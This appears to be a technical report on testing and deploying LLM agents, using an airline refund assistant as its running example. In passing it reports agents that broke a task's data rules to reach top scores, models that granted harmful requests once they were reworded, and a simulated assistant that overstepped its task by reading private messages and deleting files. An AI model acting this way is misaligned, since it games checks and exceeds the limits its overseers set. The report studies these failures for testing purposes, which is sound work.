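A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero the software always takes the highest-scoring one. The same request should then produce the same output every time, but on hosted services it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes several requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round each result, the order can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference this small can change which one scores higher.

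In an agent, one changed word can affect every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes giving Qwen3-32B the same software problem twice at temperature zero. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

They also repeated a 500-problem coding test ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature. The gap between the best and worst success rates in ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow this gap, and it cut one agent's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that lowers the temperature to get repeatable results should check whether the success rate falls.

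Hosted models can also change without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They fixed the agent versions, model names, data and instructions, but could not fix the build, load and routing behind each hosted model. The typical variation between runs of the same combination was larger than the variation between the six combinations' averages.

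Outputs in the airline's own tests can also vary because a policy search returns different passages after an update, a booking record changes between runs, or customers word the same request differently. Engineers can tell these causes apart if the trace records the model version, the policy date and every tool result.

### Turning a requirement into a test

"The assistant should be reliable" is too vague to test. "The assistant handles at least 99% of refund requests correctly" is testable, once the airline has defined "correctly" and decided which requests count. The simplest test runs the assistant n times and allows no failures. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of passing is pⁿ. For 95% confidence, an assistant at 99% or below should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

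0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The airline therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. An assistant that falls short of the requirement would pass this test less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that an assistant that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement.

| Required success rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
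| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Good systems often fail this test. An assistant with a true success rate of 99.5% meets the requirement but passes all 299 runs only 22% of the time, and one at 99.9% passes 74% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 runs raises that 74% to 92%. This is often worth the extra runs, because a failed test of a good system also wastes time.

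The airline has to set the number of runs and permitted failures in advance. If it repeats a failed 299-run test on the same assistant, one that succeeds on exactly 99% of runs has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts. At the $0.80 per airline task that He and colleagues reported for Soteria, 299 runs would cost about $240, and checking whether each result is correct may cost more.

### What breaks the calculation

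Repeated cases are the most common problem. Thirty requests run ten times each produce 300 results, but if the assistant always handles a given request the same way, nine of the ten runs add no information, and 30 successes support only a 90% success rate. If each request runs m times and the results for the same request have a correlation of ρ, then n results are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 results are equivalent to about 55. Results for different requests can also be correlated, for example when the whole test takes place on an afternoon when the policy search happens to be working well.

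Unrepresentative test cases can do more harm. Suppose 5% of customers mention an illness, the assistant mishandles all their requests, and the test set contains none. The assistant could pass all 299 runs and still fail one customer in twenty. Drawing the test requests at random from recent customer messages avoids this, although a random sample may contain too few rare and costly cases. The airline should test and report those separately.

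Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and, as with the certificate, evidence from the exact configuration in use. The flight-delay experiment illustrates the first two. Ten of its 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. If the definition of failure had ignored those rules, the seven would have counted as the best results. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the finished programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement.

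The calculation also assumes that the check detects every failure. If it detects only 70%, 299 accepted outputs support a success rate of about 98.6% instead of 99%.

### Average success, retries and pass^k

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates three questions about repeated attempts: how often a system succeeds with one opportunity, how often it succeeds when it may retry, and how often it succeeds on every attempt. If a system succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, and attempts are independent, the three measures are averages over all tasks of:

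- pₜ for one attempt
- 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ for at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k
- pₜᵏ for success on all k attempts, which is pass^k

Systems with the same average can differ greatly on the other two measures. The table compares three that each succeed 90% of the time.

| System | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Half the tasks at 100%, half at 80% | 90% | Almost 100% | 58% |
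| Nine tasks in ten at 100%, the rest at 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For the system with two kinds of task, pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or about 58%. When failures are concentrated on fewer tasks, fewer sets of eight attempts contain a failure. The last system has the worst pass@8 but would be the easiest to use safely, because the airline could find the tasks it always fails and send them to staff.

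A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A coding agent can try five times and keep a program that passes the tests. The refund assistant sends its first answer to the customer, so pass^k describes its service better. The two measures can differ widely. In one of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

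If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. With five successes in six runs and k = 4, five of the 15 possible groups leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

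Most benchmarks report only average success, so they can't show whether consistency has improved along with it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) proposes twelve metrics on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and consume similar resources |
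| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up under tool failures, changed tool formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and the Brier score, which combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent follows its rules, and how severe its violations are |

With T tasks and p̂ₜ as the share of runs that succeeded on task t, outcome consistency is:

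C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The three systems in the pass^8 table would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1 if their success rates were known exactly. An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so the metric should be reported with accuracy. Scores are also too high on average when each task is run only a few times. With the study's five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

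Prompt robustness compares accuracy on reworded instructions with accuracy on the originals:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks with the original wording and 72% with new wording scores 0.9 (72/80). Because the formula compares averages, an agent would still score 1 if rewording made it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed. A developer should also check how the result of each task changed.

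Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including ambiguous specifications. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

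Part of this gap may come from the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models already coped well with tool failures and changed formats, so those metrics had little room to rise. Outcome consistency is better evidence because it was low and could have risen a lot. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Many models handled a failed tool better than a reworded instruction. Models did become noticeably better at matching their confidence to their success.

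### Easy questions in four versions

The newest models in the Princeton study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times, and the researchers estimated pass^4 from those answers. The table shows the top five of the 18 models.

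| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all four tries at one question | Correct on all four tries at all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The last column averages 86%. Asking the same question four times lowers scores only slightly, so most of the fall comes from requiring right answers to all four variants. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, so random variation explains only part of it. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers, so a tester who tried only one of them would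 probably have missed the problem.

Small differences between models on one try become large when every answer has to be right (last column). Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. Its refusals to answer account for 4.4 of those 29.4 points.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had gotten wrong, so these figures don't estimate failure rates in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, but nobody asked them to answer all four variants four times. Visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers, so the text questions are a better guide for an assistant that reads only text. The top nine models got between 83% and 97% of the text question families entirely right.

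### Testing the parts and the whole

Repeated runs of the whole assistant are the most expensive kind of test, so it makes sense to find ordinary software faults earlier. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, work at BMW and Amazon Web Services and adapt the usual levels of software testing to agents. They replace the language model with a mock, a stand-in that returns a scripted reply, and use automatic assertions to compare the trace with the expected behavior. For the refund assistant, the levels might look like this:

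| Level | Example | Language model | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The payment tool rejects a $350 refund on a $300 ticket. | None | One |
| Integration test | A scripted draft proposes $300 for booking 1047, and the trace shows that the payment tool received that amount and booking number. | Mock | One |
| Whole-system test | A customer's message leads to the right reply, payment and booking record. | Real | Many |

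The tests in the first two rows need only one run per case because they are deterministic. A mock makes it easy to test rare situations, such as a draft that proposes a negative refund. But it can't show how often the real model would produce that draft, or whether the model would choose the right tool.

Even with a perfect model, component tests can miss faults in how the parts work together. Suppose a customer sends the same refund request from two browser windows, ten seconds apart, and the booking record takes a minute to show a payment. Both runs find no earlier refund in the record, so both drafts propose $300. The checking model correctly accepts each draft, and the payment tool pays each approved request once. Every component passes its own tests, yet the airline pays $600 and breaks R4. Whole-system tests that send one request at a time will also miss this fault, however many times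 they run, so the airline should also test realistic sequences of requests.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers and describes five assumptions of component testing that agents often violate: a repeated test gives the same result, evidence about the parts supports claims about the whole, explicit rules can capture the requirements, the environment stays stable, and a system that was correct at release remains correct. Of the papers, 105 mainly concern behavior and only 14 concern whether results stay valid over time. These counts measure researchers' attention, not the quality of their methods, but they suggest that developers will find little guidance on when to repeat a test.

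### Turning published claims into tests

The airline wrote its own specification, but it rents its models, and the developers of those models publish specifications of a kind. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and expected behavior. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, turned safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 into tests:

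1. Software extracted 178 statements about self-harm, violence and bias. Three researchers judged that 56 of them made a claim about the model.
2. The researchers found that prompts could test 29 of the 56 claims. Most of the rest concerned internal behavior or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.
3. They matched these claims with 97 requests that a model should refuse, taken from a public benchmark. At least one request tested 17 of the 29 claims.
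4. Software reworded the requests, for example by replacing a word with a synonym or deleting an adverb, and produced 1,836 variants.
5. Three automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with a variant.
6. People reviewed all 312 and confirmed 19.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. But for nine of the claims the requests covered, even one wrongly granted request is a counterexample, and the 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine.

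The 293 unconfirmed cases show why failures flagged by automatic testing need checking. In a sample of 150 variants, 89% kept the harmful intent of the original, but only 28% of the flagged variants clearly did. If rewording accidentally makes a request harmless, the model is more likely to answer it, so faulty tests are overrepresented among the apparent failures. Repetition alone wouldn't have removed these faulty tests. When Moshood and colleagues reran the flagged variants four more times, about 80% of the responses still counted as compliance.

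How serious the counterexamples are depends on the wording of each claim. The statement in Claude Opus 4.8's card that it "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" described results on a particular question-answering benchmark, but the researchers read it much more broadly and tested it with requests for offensive slurs. They also agreed only moderately (κ = 0.46) on which claims a wrongly granted request would contradict. One confirmed failure disproves "the model refuses such requests" but not "the model refuses at least 99% of such requests". The 19 failures were roughly 0.6% of about 3,400 responses, although people reviewed only the flagged ones and may have missed others. Developers could make their claims much easier to test by stating a rate and the kinds of request it covers.

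The airline can use the same method on its own contract, because each rule already has a number. It would link each test to the rules it could show to be broken, and list any rule without a test as "not covered". Moshood and colleagues label a rule that has passed every test so far "no counterexample observed", which is more accurate than "verified". A hundred passing tests about refunds may all concern R1 and R2 and leave R8, the rule for customers who mention a death or an illness, untested.

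## Finding the faulty component and replacing it safely

A failed test shows that the refund assistant broke a rule, but not which component caused the failure. Suppose a customer paid $300 for a ticket, got $80 back because of a pricing error, and cancels five hours after booking. R4 limits the refund to $220, but the assistant tells the customer they will get $300. The airline can start by comparing what each component did, as recorded in the trace, with what it was supposed to do.

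| Component | What the trace shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy retriever | It returned the current refund rules. | Met its contract |
| Drafting model | Its input listed the earlier $80 refund, but it proposed $300. | Broke R4 |
| Checking model | It accepted the draft. | Missed the violation |
| Payment tool | It blocked the payment, because total refunds would have exceeded the price. | Met its contract |

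Correcting either the draft or the check would have kept the promise from reaching the customer. But a system can also fail when every component meets its contract, as when two browser windows led to a double refund. Song therefore sorts failures by what has to change. If the contract and the test scenarios both cover the situation, the fault is in the implementation or its data. If the contract covers it but no scenario does, the team adds a scenario. If no rule clearly applies, the contract's owner has to revise the contract. If the trace contains too little evidence, the team leaves the case unassessed.

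Many errors in a trace do not cause a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed debates between agents with 500 successful ones and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successes. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each group. The biggest difference was that agents stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. A developer who blames the first mistake in a trace will therefore often blame the wrong step.

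A trace alone also can't show whether its contents are correct. If it records that the retriever returned the "current" rules, only the airline's policy register can show whether they were current. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the general point in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If two runs leave the same record and only one is faulty, no check that reads only the record can be right about both.

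### Replaying the run

A developer can use a replay to test whether a particular step caused the failure. The developer restores the saved state at that step, corrects the step's output by hand and runs the later components again. If the assistant still promises $300 when given the right policy passages, the retriever isn't the cause. If it succeeds when the developer changes the draft to $220, the components after the draft can handle a correct one. The developer should run the original and corrected versions several times each, because a single result could be chance.

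Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the "decisive error" in *DCFA* as the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. If no single correction is enough, it is the action whose correction reduces the failure most. In their example, a search misses some information and an agent then makes up the missing content. They blame the made-up content, because a later search could have filled the gap. But a complete first search would also have prevented the failure, so their definition could just as well point to the search. The refund assistant's contract resolves this ambiguity. R7 requires the assistant to make no decision when the policy is missing, so the model that invented a rule is at fault even if the retriever also needs repair.

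### How well models find the fault

Reading traces by hand is slow. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts studied 150 traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work. Developers would like a model to do this instead, but the results so far are poor.

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains failed runs in which people have marked the agent and step responsible. According to Wang and colleagues, the best methods at the time found the right step in about 15% of ten-step traces, where a random guess would be right 10% of the time. In traces of around 100 steps, they almost never found it. Wang and colleagues' method has a model list suspicious steps, map which steps depend on which, and estimate how correcting each suspicious step would change the outcome. It improved accuracy on the right step by up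 to 8.27% over earlier methods. Even with that gain, a method that starts at 15% would still be wrong more than three times in four. The method is also given the correct answer, which a developer has for a test but often not for a customer's complaint, and it estimates the effects of corrections without running them.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes another approach, AgenTracer, which trains a small model on replayed runs and on runs with planted faults. Planting faults is also a good way to test a diagnosing model. The airline could give the drafting model an outdated policy in 50 runs and count how often the diagnosing model identifies the retriever as the faulty component.

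Diagnoses can also vary between models and between runs. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judge models that saw only the final response and the correct answer disagreed about why the same runs had failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look for the cause of failures in online services. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the cause in at least one run for 89% of cases, but in every run for only 51%.

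Much of the trouble came from how agents searched for evidence. When the researchers led agents from the symptoms towards the cause, without giving them new information, the share of cases that agents solved in most runs rose by 14% to 70%. In the researchers' own system, ordinary code chooses which service to examine next, while a model judges one service at a time and can revise its verdict. This matters when, for example, a database runs out of memory because other services are sending it too much traffic. Someone acting on a hasty diagnosis would restart the database and leave the traffic problem in place. On a measure that rewards being right in most runs, the system scored on average seven times as high as the standard agents. For now, a model's diagnosis is best treated as a list of suspected causes to confirm by replay.

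### Swapping components

A developer can also replace one component and rerun the same tests, as Stoica and colleagues suggest. Pitre and colleagues made such comparisons on questions that require several linked facts. Giving the agents a search tool cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4%. In another comparison, increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

Such a swap measures a component's effect only in combination with the others. Cemri and colleagues counted how often agents needlessly repeated steps in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents play roles in a software company. They ran each system 100 times with each of two models.

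| Model | Runs with repeated steps in ChatDev | Runs with repeated steps in MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 97 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 96 | 35 |

A team that started with CodeLlama in ChatDev would cut the number to 35 by changing both the model and the system, but would see no improvement from changing only the model (96) or only the system (99). If it tested one change at a time, it might conclude that neither matters. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one component depends on another.

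A factorial experiment reveals interactions by testing every combination. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for running such experiments and a trial of it on a question-answering system. The trial combined three kinds of retrieval, three models, and a dummy component that did nothing and could be switched on or off. Each of the 18 resulting versions answered the same 50 questions, and a judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 against the correct one. The table shows the average score for each pairing of retrieval and model, including both the versions with the dummy on and those with it off.

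| Retrieval | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Two closest passages | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Best two of twelve, chosen by a model | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.78 |

Upgrading only the model in the weakest version adds 0.77 points, and upgrading only the retrieval adds 1.23. Adding both gains to the starting score predicts 2.36, which is above the maximum of 2. The actual score with both upgrades is 1.78, because a small model can take the answer from a good passage instead of relying on its own stored knowledge. Swapping one component at a time would still have found the best combination, but it would have greatly overstated the value of the larger model, which adds only 0.19 points when used with the best retrieval.

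The tool correctly found no significant effect for the dummy component. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random 500 times, it reported false effects 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Two people who scored 61 of the answers agreed closely with the judge, though comparing a short answer with the correct one is easy. The sizes of the effects are better evidence than their significance levels, because each version answered each question only once and the software warned that the significance levels were unstable.

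Cost is the main obstacle to testing every combination. Five components with three versions each make 243 combinations. Running 50 refund requests through each, at the $0.80 per airline task reported for Soteria, would cost $9,720. The airline should first use traces and replays to narrow the search to two or three components. It could also test a planned subset of the combinations, but then it couldn't separate some interactions between components from other effects.

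### Whether poor specifications cause most failures

The ChatDev and MetaGPT counts come from Cemri and colleagues' larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups. The percentages below add up to about 100, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of all traces.

| Group | Types of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|
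| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Coordination | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) | 32.4% |
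| Checking | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

The experts derived the types from the 150 traces they read. Three annotators then labeled 15 traces in three rounds, discussing disagreements and revising the definitions after each round, until their agreement reached a κ of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 labeled the full collection. Measured against human labels, it found 77% of the failures, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. Its overall κ with the human labels was 0.77, or 0.58 without worked examples in the prompt.

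System design and coordination together account for about 77% of failures. Hayes uses a similar figure in *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems* to blame specifications. But the failure types describe what went wrong, not why, and none of them is a missing or unclear specification. One type is disobeying a specification, which is a different fault from lacking one. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a Wordle game without a fixed list of words, it wrote one with a fixed list. The instruction was clear, so a clearer one would probably not have helped. They acknowledge that this type of failure can come from the system's design, a poor prompt or the model's limits.

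Their repair experiments are more direct evidence. ChatDev originally completed 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. Better role descriptions, which also told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases, raised this to 34.4%. A review loop that continued until one agent confirmed that the program had passed every review raised it to 40.6%. These are gains of only three and five tasks over the original score. Even if the review loop broke nothing that had worked before, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

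In six runs of 200 school mathematics problems, a clearer prompt with a checking step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among three specialized agents had no significant effect with GPT-4, but it helped GPT-4o about as much as the better prompt did. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, explicit roles had no detectable effect. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in a later post that feedback from their automatic labels improved agents by 53% in the best case.

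Ion Stoica, Matei Zaharia and Joseph Gonzalez wrote both this study and the paper that calls for better specifications. The study supports a modest version of their argument, that clearer instructions and better checks can improve a system without a better model. It doesn't show that specifications are the main bottleneck, because nobody measured how many failures a better specification would have prevented. The traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models probably follow clear instructions more reliably.

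### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Once a developer has found the faulty component, software can do part of the repair. In DSPy, a framework for building programs from language models, the developer describes each step's inputs and outputs and supplies a function that scores the results. An optimizer then tries different instructions and examples and keeps the ones that score best.

A score shows that a prompt failed but not why. GEPA, a newer method, gives a model the traces and error messages from failed cases and asks it for a specific change to the prompt. For example, from the message "offered $300, limit $220, earlier refund $80", the model could work out that the prompt needs an instruction to subtract earlier refunds. Song cites results in which GEPA performed better and needed far fewer trial runs than reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself.

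Both methods improve only what the metric measures. Suppose the airline's metric counts how often the assistant and the staff make the same decision to refund or decline. The assistant would get full marks for promising $300 instead of $220 because the metric ignores the amount. Including the amount helps, but the optimizer could still accept one violation of R4 in exchange for three correct answers elsewhere. Song prevents this trade by keeping a new prompt only if it does at least as well in every group of scenarios, does better in at least one and leads to no prohibited actions. The optimizer also isn't allowed to change the criteria that determine its score.

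This rule can reject a good prompt because of one unlucky result in a small group. It can also accept a bad prompt that scores well by luck, especially if the optimizer tries hundreds of candidates. The airline should therefore also run hidden tests on the chosen prompt.

### An update that raises accuracy and breaks a rule

This example is constructed, though Song makes a similar point with the same rise in accuracy. The airline tests a new drafting model on 500 requests the old one has already handled. Accuracy rises from 86% (430 requests) to 91% (455).

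| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 415 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 30 |

Both versions had the same result on 445 requests, so only the other 55 show which is better. If the update made no overall difference, a changed result would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure. McNemar's test measures how far the results depart from an even split:

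χ² = (|40 − 15| − 1)² / (40 + 15) = 576 / 55 ≈ 10.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A split as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time, so the new version is almost certainly more accurate on requests like these.

The airline should still stop the release. In all 15 new failures, the customer had already received a partial refund, and the new model offered the full price again. The old version never broke R4 on these requests. On R4 alone, there are no fixes and 15 new failures. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 0.006% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁵). But the airline doesn't need a significance test, because R4 is a prohibition and one confirmed violation is enough to fail it.

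Comparing the costs leads to the same decision. Suppose the old version had needlessly sent the 40 fixed cases to staff. At the earlier figures of $8 per staff review and $200 per wrong answer, the update saves $320 and costs $3,000.

The airline can keep the old version running while it repairs the new one. The safest repair is to have code calculate the maximum refund and reject any draft that exceeds it, instead of adding another sentence to the prompt. The airline then has to rerun all 500 requests, because the repair could undo some of the 40 fixes. The 15 failures become permanent regression tests, and Song forbids dropping a failing test just to get a release approved. Developers have now studied these 15 cases, so the final check before release needs new hidden cases.

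### When the provider changes the model

The airline can't always choose when to make such a change, because providers update hosted models and retire old ones. Song argues that most changes in an agent's behavior start outside the team that runs it, but gives no measurements. The best evidence so far comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that stated requirements held up better than unstated ones when the model version changed.

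Switching to another company's model can also change which failures are common. Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT had 39% fewer system-design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many verification failures with both. A team switching between these models would need to look for different problems, even if the overall success rate stayed the same.

Song treats a forced change of model as a new release that has to pass the same tests as any other. For each release, the team records the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, policies and contract that ran together, so that it can restore them all at once. The team can't restore a release once the provider has withdrawn its model. The paired test also needs the old model's results, which nobody can produce after the retirement date. The airline should therefore run the old model on its full test set before that date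 and save the outputs and traces. The test set should include many rare cases, such as customers with earlier refunds, because the airline won't be able to get the old model's answers to requests it adds later.

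## Deciding which actions can run without human approval

A refund assistant that passes its tests will still make some mistakes, so the airline has to decide which actions an employee should approve before they run. Stoica and colleagues set three conditions for letting a system act without human approval. The task needs a clear solution specification, software must be able to check the solution and interpret the result of that check, and the specification must include any context that a reviewer would otherwise supply from memory.

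A full refund five hours after booking can meet these conditions, because code can read the times and the price. But an employee might know that a manager told staff to waive the 24-hour deadline because a storm had closed the airport. Until someone adds the waiver to the policy, an automatic check will reject refunds that the airline wants to pay.

The conditions are stricter than necessary when mistakes do little harm. For example, a policy search can run without approval even though no exact check can show that it found the best passages.

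### How much freedom agents have in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents. It reports that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, 70% use off-the-shelf models with prompts and no further training, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation.

The survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* had 306 respondents, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use. The full paper gives the survey's size as 306, while the abstract of the 2026 conference version gives it as 86. Neither number is the base for the three headline results, because every survey question was optional and one result comes from the interviews.

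| Result | Base | 95% range, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| 68% take at most ten steps | 60 survey responses | 56% to 79% |
| 70% use off-the-shelf models | 14 of the 20 interviewed teams | 48% to 85% |
| 74% use human evaluation | 31 survey responses | 57% to 86% |

The samples weren't random, as many participants came through the researchers' professional networks. Respondents could also choose several evaluation methods, so the 74% in the last result who use human evaluation may not mainly depend on it.

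A survey of successful deployments can't show why they succeeded. Short runs may have helped these agents reach production, but if abandoned projects kept their runs just as short, the limit made no difference. The answers also don't show how many errors the human reviewers caught.

The data date from April to November 2025, and people have since given agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had probably switched from approving each action to watching the work. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to involve a person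 in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls itself, and almost half of them were for software engineering.

Business surveys from late 2026 show wide use of autonomy and some doubts about it. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said that agents could make or approve material decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of companies that let some changes go live on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

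### When a review is worth its cost

The airline can decide from its own errors and costs. Let e be the share of actions that are wrong, L the average loss from an error, s the share of errors that a reviewer catches and c the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost if:

e × L × s > c

Suppose a wrong payment costs $300 and a quick approval costs $4, compared with the earlier figure of $8 for staff to handle a whole request. At a 2% error rate, the average loss is $6 per payment, so review is worthwhile if it catches more than two-thirds of errors. At 0.5%, the average loss is $1.50, so review costs more than it saves even if it catches every error. With a perfect reviewer, the break-even error rate is $4/$300, or about 1.33%.

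The airline should use the upper confidence limit of the error rate in this formula, not the observed rate. If it tests 100 payments and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit is still almost 3%. At that rate, the average loss would be nearly $9. The airline would have to test 224 payments without finding an error to bring the limit below 1.33%. This caution is needed because a company that stops reviewing the actions with the lowest observed error rates will include some whose rates were low only by chance. Once it stops reviewing them, it also loses its main way of noticing the mistake.

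Rare, severe harms need separate treatment. If one action in 100,000 exposes the airline's passenger list, at a cost of $1 million, such leaks add $10 to the average cost per action, more than the $6 from ordinary payment errors. Yet there is a 99% chance that no leak would occur in 1,000 test runs. The airline should block actions that could expose the list in software or require approval every time, however low the average cost looks.

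### How often reviewers approve mistakes

The formula depends heavily on s, which can be low. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed those seven actions 40% of the time (96 of 238 decisions). Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as the 30 for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but the figure is still 32% without that call. About a third of the group let the assistant read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

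Another group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which only postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that the assistant asked about. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the finding that people in both groups approved too many actions.

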